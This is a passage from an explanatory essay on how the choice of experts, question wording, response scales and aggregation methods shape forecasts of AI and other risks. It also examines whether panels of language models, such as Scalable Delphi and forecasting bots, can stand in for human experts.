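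Some questions will be informative only if the unlikely outcome occurs. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09 to 1. Questions about catastrophes before 2030 will separate the groups even less if no catastrophe occurs, because most participants thought catastrophes very unlikely.

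Questions about ordinary quantities will do more to separate good forecasters from bad ones. These quantities include global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, the cost of hydrogen, labour force participation in rich countries and the number of deadly international health emergencies. Few of them depend mainly on AI benchmarks, so they could show whether the people who were right about AI have a broader skill or just held one correct belief about that technology. Researchers would need to score the AI questions separately. Otherwise, if AI keeps advancing quickly, the people who expected this in 2022 will be rewarded again for the same belief.

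## What the choice of experts and questions decides

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so mistakes in producing it go uncorrected. The organisers have to decide which experts to invite, how to word the question, which scale to offer, and how to combine and report the answers. Each choice can change the result a great deal.

### Choosing experts by reputation

Organisers usually invite people with long experience, many publications and a good reputation among colleagues. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether such people give better answers. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 specialists in subjects such as epidemiology, quarantine and frog biology described their backgrounds to one another. They then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well each person in the room would do on a set of factual questions. They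 answered five to ten questions alone, discussed them, and answered again.

The participants agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, although some groups consisted mostly of strangers. But these ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. Across six workshops and two rounds, none of the 12 correlations between rated status and accuracy was significant.

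Status may still help predict accuracy. A workshop of 20 people is too small to reliably detect a correlation below about 0.44. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation of about 0.18 between status and accuracy after the discussion, just short of statistical significance. Testing people on so few questions also makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. Even so, a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

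Burgman and colleagues recommend broad panels because the group's average usually did at least as well as its best-regarded member. This comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's average from after the discussion but that member's answers from before it. They also recommend a formal and open procedure for choosing the panel, which lets outsiders see who is missing but not what those people would have said.

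### Averaging two camps

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views look for evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. An "existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

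At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public rather than anything the sceptics had told them. The participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would narrow the gap between the two groups. The answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow it by only about 5% on average.

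The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the group's average depends on how many people the organisers invited from each camp. The table assumes that all 22 participants give their own camp's median.

| Concerned | Sceptics | Average | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 12 | 9.2% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| 12 | 10 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 17 | 5 | 15.5% | 6.9% | 20% |

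Replacing two sceptics with two concerned participants can multiply the median by more than 160. The average changes less, but it makes sense only to someone who thinks each camp's probability of being right equals its share of the panel. The organisers chose equal camps to study the disagreement, so the equal numbers are not evidence that the camps are equally likely to be right or that their views are equally common.

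An official should therefore check whether the difference between the two figures matters for the decision. Both camps would see the sense in a precaution worth taking against a 0.1% risk, but they would disagree about one worth taking only above 1%. Some of the sceptics called 1% a high risk.

The choice of question also created part of the gap. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. An organiser who asked only this question would have reported near-agreement. The camps disagree mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

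Publishing individual answers lets readers combine them in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, an archive of the project's data, includes each participant's forecasts on the 2030 questions under an alias. But the forecasts still come from 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed.

A second panel is a better check on recruitment because it shows how much the answer depends on who gives it, though it does not show which panel is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress, at its recent pace, in two years. The median probability was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. An analyst cannot simply adjust for the type of panel, because superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts, as the Forecasting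 Research Institute found for eight-hour software tasks.

### A year or a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 of these researchers gave in October 2023. One question was when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly chosen half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach each one. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that it would happen by each date.

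The estimated chance reached 50% after 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities, and after 34 years when it fixed the dates. People who see a date 50 years ahead may take it as a hint that the answer could be that distant, but the survey was not designed to find out why the answers differ.

Combining both halves gave 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The results from the two wordings differed by more than that. The change is still credible, because both surveys used both wordings, and even the wording that gave later dates produced 34 years, less than the combined 37 years in 2022. Surveys like this one can therefore be better at showing that opinion has moved than at giving a date.

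A separate group of 774 respondents answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks. The wording may not be the only cause. Before answering, the occupations group had to consider four occupations, including surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group had to assume that no major disruption would hold science back. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't due to chance.

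A journalist could truthfully report either 2047 or 2116 as the researchers' forecast. Grace and colleagues guard against this by assigning the wordings at random and publishing all the results. Readers can then see that the forecast depends on the wording, but they can't tell which wording comes closest to what researchers believe. Asking the same people both questions and letting them revise conflicting answers would help more.

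### Small probabilities on a percentage scale

The largest known effect of a response scale comes from a follow-up to the 2022 existential risk tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It then asked for the chance as "1 in X", after showing ten examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

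Answers on a percentage scale tend to overstate small probabilities. Most people answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times too high for someone who thinks the risk is one in a million. Mistakes also tend to raise the average, because an answer can be far too high but can't go below zero. If 95 experts give a risk of 1 in 100,000 and five misread the question and answer 20%, the average is about 1%.

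titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. An average of answers this far apart depends almost entirely on the highest ones, because one answer of 1 in 10 adds as much to the total as ten billion answers of 1 in 100 billion.

The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gives at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that these researchers mean roughly what they say. Someone who believed the risk was tiny would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. The first reason is weak, because the public sample also had a median of 5% before its answers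 fell sharply. The other reasons are better, but they rely on answers given on the same percentage scale.

The follow-up changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows which caused the drop. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning experts to four groups that answer in either percentages or odds, with or without examples. To learn which format gives more accurate answers, they would also need seed questions about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning.

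### The 2026 study of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had to make all these choices in their Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In three rounds between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

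If organisations carried on as they were, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Even if governments and companies took "pragmatic" measures, the average was above 5% for every risk.

**What counts as a catastrophe.** The scale covers ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe can be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" or the global collapse of democracy. The scale labels the financial level "economic collapse", although $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Experts who relied on that label would give a much lower probability than those who used the dollar figure.

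The scale also doesn't specify whether the loss must come from one event. One expert wrote that the cost of biased AI decisions would be "extremely difficult to keep under $20b annually". Five years at that rate would add up to $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even without a single disaster. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion. The researchers had raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion after a pilot test, since some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

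The study compares its results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Forecasters there gave AI a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing one by 2030. The panels also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but the two sets of estimates are for very different events. A regulator who reads "21.5%" cannot tell how much of it reflects the risk of mass death and how much reflects the risk of financial loss. Separate questions about deaths and financial losses would have shown this, but they would have made the survey longer.

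The scale itself can add to the estimated chance of a catastrophe. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might divide the 100 points evenly, giving 20 to each of the five levels. If a quarter of a panel did this and everyone else gave a catastrophe no chance, the panel's average estimate for a catastrophe would be 5%.

The ratings for one of the 24 risks suggest that something like this happened. This risk concerns the welfare of AI systems, but the scale has no category for harm to AI, so experts were instructed to adapt the human rights category. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues leave this risk out of their charts and warn readers not to interpret its low rating. Its estimated chance of catastrophe is still above 5%, even though experts struggled to interpret the question, so a figure above 5% is weak evidence that the other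 risks are dangerous. The data are public, so anyone can count the even splits and recalculate the results with medians.

The researchers could track response rates for experts they emailed or colleagues nominated, but not for those who came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Of the 826 people emailed or nominated, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If those 163 put a risk at 12% on average and the other 663 would have put it at 2%, the average for all 826 would be 4%.

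Experts also chose which risks they were qualified to rate. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, with the fewest rating environmental harm. People who specialise in a danger may know most about it, but they may also have chosen the specialism because the danger worried them. The results suggest that this self-selection affects the ranking. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity among the specialists who rated it, but eighth when the whole panel picked its top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, which makes that result more trustworthy.

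AI Impacts had a lower response rate, 15%, but did more to check whether this mattered. It wrote to about 20,000 authors without mentioning risk in the invitation, offered payment, and compared the people who answered with those who didn't. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part. Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. This makes it unlikely that the result came from people already preoccupied with AI risk, although the 85% who didn't answer may have differed in some other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern, that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

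In the Delphi study, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. If a published average of 12% covered only those who finished, and everyone who left would have said zero, the average for the full panel would be 9.4%. Drop-out therefore can't explain the high figures, but it could affect whether the average for a risk is above or below 10%.

The business-as-usual figures would imply at least a 93% chance that one or more of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe by late 2030 if the risks were independent, but only a 21.5% chance if the catastrophes always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall chance, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

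The risks overlap. An attack with an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. "Competitive dynamics", with 16.6%, is a reason why companies might release unsafe systems that then cause one of the other harms, rather than a separate harm. Asking the experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have shown whether their separate answers were consistent with their overall view.

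The study is still useful for seeing which dangers worry specialists and why, since it publishes many of their comments. Its percentages are much less reliable, and officials should not compare them directly with the risk limits for dams, although the researchers suggest that comparison when they discuss "intolerable" risk.

### What the analyst decides

In a Delphi study, the facilitator's summary can influence the next round. A summary that opens with the most worried experts' comments might shift the other experts' views towards theirs. Saeri and colleagues used a language model to summarise the comments. Their published example covers 12 comments on AI that pursues its own goals, a risk on which 125 members of the panel claimed expertise. The researchers also showed the panel the original comments and a chart of all the ratings, which reduces the danger for experts who read past the summary.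 They could have measured the summary's effect by giving a random half of the panel the comments without the summary.

Burgman and colleagues advise using seed questions of the same kinds that the decision requires, and suggest drawing them from unpublished results, earlier cases and data from other places. At their workshops, a participant, usually the organiser, checked beforehand that the questions were reasonable. Someone outside the panel would be a better choice, because a participant who has seen the questions has an advantage.

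In Cooke's method, the background range also affects the weights. Suppose two experts are equally accurate, but one gives quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 for every question and the other gives 5, 15 and 25. On a background from 0 to 100, the second expert gets 69% of the weight. If another expert's extreme answers stretch the background to 200, the second expert's share falls to 61%. The change is modest, and analysts can easily test for it by recalculating the weights with a wider range. Dropping an expert can do more damage, as the ice-sheet panel showed, so analysts should also repeat the calculation without each expert in turn.

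Surveys raise the same issue on a larger scale. AI Impacts reports that another large survey of AI researchers apparently excluded 20% of its completed questionnaires. If all the excluded answers were at one end of the range, the published median would be the 40th or 60th percentile of the full sample. The analyst must also turn a few answers from each person into a complete curve and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Publishing the raw answers lets other analysts try different curves.

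A correctly calculated result can still be reported misleadingly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress, but 23% was the average predicted share of the panel, not a probability. An expert could be certain that 23 of 100 members would choose "rapid", and therefore certain that most would not. The institute reworded its report after a reader objected. Printing the exact question beside each result would let readers catch such errors.

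Publishing the whole plan in advance stops analysts from choosing the cut-off or formula that gives the most striking result. It also exposes mistakes. For example, Saeri and colleagues' article counts a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median, but their supplement gives the figure as 50%. This discrepancy affects their findings about who is responsible for each risk, but not those about the chances of catastrophe. However, fixing the plan in advance doesn't make a bad question any better.

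### Money and motives

Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 for the adversarial collaboration through its programme on risks from advanced AI, and its staff helped to choose the concerned participants. The funder had a view on the subject, but the project included as many sceptics as concerned participants and published the sceptics' very low forecasts. The funder's influence on the choice of concerned participants is harder to judge, because other specialists might have forecast 5% or 50%.

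The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's 188 authors work there. Two people could hardly change the averages, and the five researchers who ran the study declared no competing interests. Many of the authors were also on the panel. Authorship rewards experts for taking part, whatever they answer, but it probably appeals most to people who think the subject is important.

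An expert's employer can matter more than the funder. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more, because they see unreleased systems, but they also gain if investors believe in rapid progress. Academics have less access to these systems, and some have reputations built on other approaches. If experts disclose these interests, readers know where to be careful, but not how far to adjust the numbers.

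Reporting results separately for each group is more informative. AI Impacts did this for industry and academia, and the median for extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% in both groups, so that result does not depend on company employees. Only nine members of the Delphi panel worked at a leading AI company, which is too few for a reliable comparison of this kind.

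## Can language models take the experts' place?

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study took about three months, and most of the specialists Murray and colleagues approached about the ransomware scenario did not take part. A language model is always available and can answer the same question a thousand times, so some researchers propose using panels of language models instead of people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, gives as reasons that experts are scarce and expensive, and that few know both a field of risk and how AI systems are developed.

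The strongest claim is that a language-model panel can match a human one in minutes instead of months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round Delphi study with people takes three to four months. Their rerun of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes with each of two language models. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both of which newer models have since overtaken.

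### A Delphi study without people

Scalable Delphi keeps the steps of an ordinary Delphi study but uses a language model in every role.

1. The analyst writes the question, the assumptions and a briefing with the evidence.
2. The software gives one language model five personas, such as a malware specialist from an antivirus laboratory and a former intelligence analyst who studies attackers.
3. Each persona separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
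4. The language model, now acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
5. The personas read the summary and revise their answers.
6. The analyst combines the final answers, usually with a mean or median.

Nobody can observe most of the quantities such a panel is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable method would have to pass. A reliable method should be accurate on similar quantities with known values and improve when it receives relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong.

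To test estimates against known values, Lorenz and Fritz used three sets of hacking tasks, each with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI systems. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other systems' results. When they grouped similar estimates and compared each group's average with the true average, the typical gap was 1.6 to 4.1 points.

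Memory does not explain these results, because the errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked for the success rates on one set of tasks without showing any others. The panels also used the evidence. On two of the sets, the correlation was above 0.9 when the names of the AI systems and tasks were shown, but negative when they were hidden. Guessing near the average produces a negative correlation, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest.

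The test was easier than the experts' job, though. A panel that knows how 19 AI systems did on a set of tasks can estimate the twentieth's results from those of similar systems, but it has no similar cases for estimating how many criminal groups will take up AI. The test also used a single round with no mediator, so it is evidence that the language models can estimate success rates, but not that the Delphi procedure helps them. The ranges were much worse than the estimates, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks. The personas had not stated a confidence level, so nobody can say exactly how overconfident they were, but a regulator could not rely on those ranges.

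### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three studies that used human experts. In one, two human panels estimated the chance that attackers using AI would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points on average and Claude's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A language model can therefore agree with experts about as well as experts agree among themselves, but this is a low standard when the experts disagree this much.

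The panels diverged most on open-ended quantities and distant dates. In the ransomware study, they estimated how many criminal groups there would be if attackers had very capable AI, starting from a baseline of 10. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175. The two language models gave similar reasons, including law enforcement and a crowded market, so their reasons did not explain the gap between their estimates. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models estimated that sea level would rise about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120.

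One ransomware question shows how discussion among the AI personas can go wrong. The worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five personas in each AI panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Claude's fifth persona read the question as the human experts had and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported an average of $254,000 and one notably higher estimate, this persona cut its answer to $275,000 because it had been "an outlier on the high side".

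Emil, the engineer who had phoned the pump manufacturer, could have given way to his colleagues in the same way. Sharing reasons is supposed to prevent this, but the reasons Claude's personas wrote did not mention the multiplication. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the longer record of the model's reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Bringing nine specialists back for one badly worded question would have been hard, so being able to repeat the exercise easily is an advantage, provided somebody notices the problem.

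### Forecasting records

Contests on future events are a better test of accuracy, because the answers do not exist when the language models make their forecasts. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting and betting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

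The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are actually dataset questions. It also suggests that leading systems may be copying market prices, because the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between one language model's forecasts and the market's. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters for elicitation because a system that copies a market can't help with a target question that nobody is betting on.

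Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI systems, known as bots. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the bots gave the outcome 72% and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score −10.5. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score in each contest.

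| Contest | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals led by only 0.26 points in summer 2026 (p = 0.935), but the teams may still have differed in skill. The two figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6.6-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. Even a 6.6-point lead would be much smaller than the professionals' lead a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

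Forecasting bots do well partly because they research thoroughly. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

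### Choosing and weighting the machines

The bot team in these contests consisted of the ten best-performing bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, so selection by past record matters for bots as well as people. Selecting bots is also easier, because a bot can answer hundreds of seed questions. The analyst needs seed questions whose answers were not in the language model's training data, which usually means recent or unpublished results.

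Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, borrow Cooke's idea of weighting by seed questions. They don't use the classical model's p-value. Instead they average the logarithm of the probability that a language model gave to each correct answer, and call the result s. The weight is then

weight before rescaling = eˢ,

which is the geometric mean of those probabilities. This is far gentler than Cooke's formula. The scores of three leading language models on a hard multiple-choice exam would give them roughly 41%, 35% and 24% of the weight, whereas the classical model often gives one expert everything. Zheng and Zhang also calculate separate weights for each subject.

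The table shows the percentage of questions from this exam that each method answered correctly.

| Panel | Equal weights | Majority vote | Weights by subject | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 86.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 83.8 | 84.2 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Three leading models and five unreliable ones, economics only | 67.4 | 71.6 | 88.9 | Not reported |

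Weighting made little difference when all the models were good. With seven models of mixed quality, it beat equal weighting by four points, but using the best model alone would have done just as well. It helped most in the last row, where the researchers added five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The seed questions revealed this fault, which lowered those experts' weights for economics. A single weight for all subjects gave 84.7%.

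The number of seed questions mattered, as it does with people. On the panel of seven, weighting each model by subject did worse than giving it a single overall weight when the subject weights were based on five questions each, but better when they were based on fifty. The experiment can't show whether accuracy on seed questions carries over to real target questions, because both sets came from the same exam.

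### How many independent opinions?

Five personas may not replace five experts. In the rerun of the ransomware study, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between personas on the same language model and 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. An analyst who looked only at the final answers from one model could mistake their near-agreement for certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models.

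*Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested personas on a much larger scale. It gave a language model more than 2,000 of them and had it answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The personas did not measurably improve the forecasts, and the model's answers varied far less than the human forecasters' answers.

Personas can disagree if the analyst builds them from people's real opinions. In 60 simulated debates on public policy, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that such personas began with more varied views than human groups. But the discussions that followed did not work like human ones. The human groups had moved towards agreement on what to do, whereas the personas moved towards agreement only on the considerations.

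Using models from different companies helps more, but they may share errors because they learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts would leave 85% of one model's error variance.

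The figure of 0.77 overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcome. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

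Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, trying every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four different models. Removing xAI's Grok 4 from it lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 100. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts resembled the others' less. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a similar pattern when it fitted a formula to combine 15 models. The formula tended to give more weight to models with independent errors than to the most accurate ones, though with so few models the pattern could be due to chance.

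Human panels may lose independence as well if their members consult the same few models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After he allowed for new evidence, the human forecasts did not move significantly towards the models' forecasts, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured.

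### If this, then what?

Most target questions in elicitation are conditional, for example on attackers having a certain AI system. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the best superforecasters are still ahead. The parity on ForecastBench is therefore not yet a good reason to rely on AI systems for the conditional estimates in a risk model. The institute is preparing a new test.

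Decisions usually depend on causal effects, which are even harder to estimate. Suppose officials evacuate a town only in years when its volcano shows warning signs. The chance of an eruption is 30% in those years and 1% in the others. A correct conditional forecast gives 30% if officials evacuate and 1% if they don't, even though evacuating has no effect on the volcano. To estimate the effect of evacuating, the forecaster has to compare years with the same warning signs.

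A language model could answer a question about each of the 1,024 combinations of ten such yes-or-no factors, which no human panel would do. The comparison would still be misleading if the list left out an important factor. Alexander knows of no studies of how well this works.

In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened if events had gone differently. The institute therefore plans to test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game and replay it many times from the same point. If war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 replays, the true probability is about 30%, and they can score a forecast against that figure instead of a single outcome. They can also reload the game, make one change, such as adding a treaty, and play it another 1,000 times. If war now breaks out in 200, the treaty has lowered the risk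 by about 10 percentage points.

Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world. Alexander hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions will be similar in both, which is plausible but untested. Success in Freeciv would also not show that AI systems can forecast a subject that is changing quickly. Like people, they have underestimated progress in AI.

### What people still have to do

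Language models still need a person to write the question. In the ransomware study, GPT-5.1's personas flagged an inconsistency in the worksheet, but four of the five resolved it differently from the human experts. Someone who knew what the estimate was for could have clarified the worksheet in one sentence.

People also have to check the evidence and supply what is missing. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to the briefing on ice sheets, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, so an error in the briefing could presumably move them as much. De Neufville says that AI forecasters cannot always read web pages that people can. Some of the most useful evidence isn't written down. For a language model to take account of the eight-week wait for a new pump, someone like Emil would have had to phone the manufacturer and pass on the answer.

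*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says simulated experts could supplement human experts or replace them, and suggests that specialists give the models their knowledge in ordinary language. It recommends a structured process like the one used with human experts, and regards calibration against known answers as a major unsolved problem. An analyst with hundreds of quantities to estimate could have language models estimate all of them, find the few that affect the decision most, and reserve the human experts' time for those.

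De Neufville thinks using forecasts may now be harder than producing them, because decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Language models can answer these questions at length, but they cannot take responsibility for the answers. If officials keep a town open because a forecast put the chance of an eruption at 1%, and the volcano erupts, they will have to explain why they trusted the forecast.
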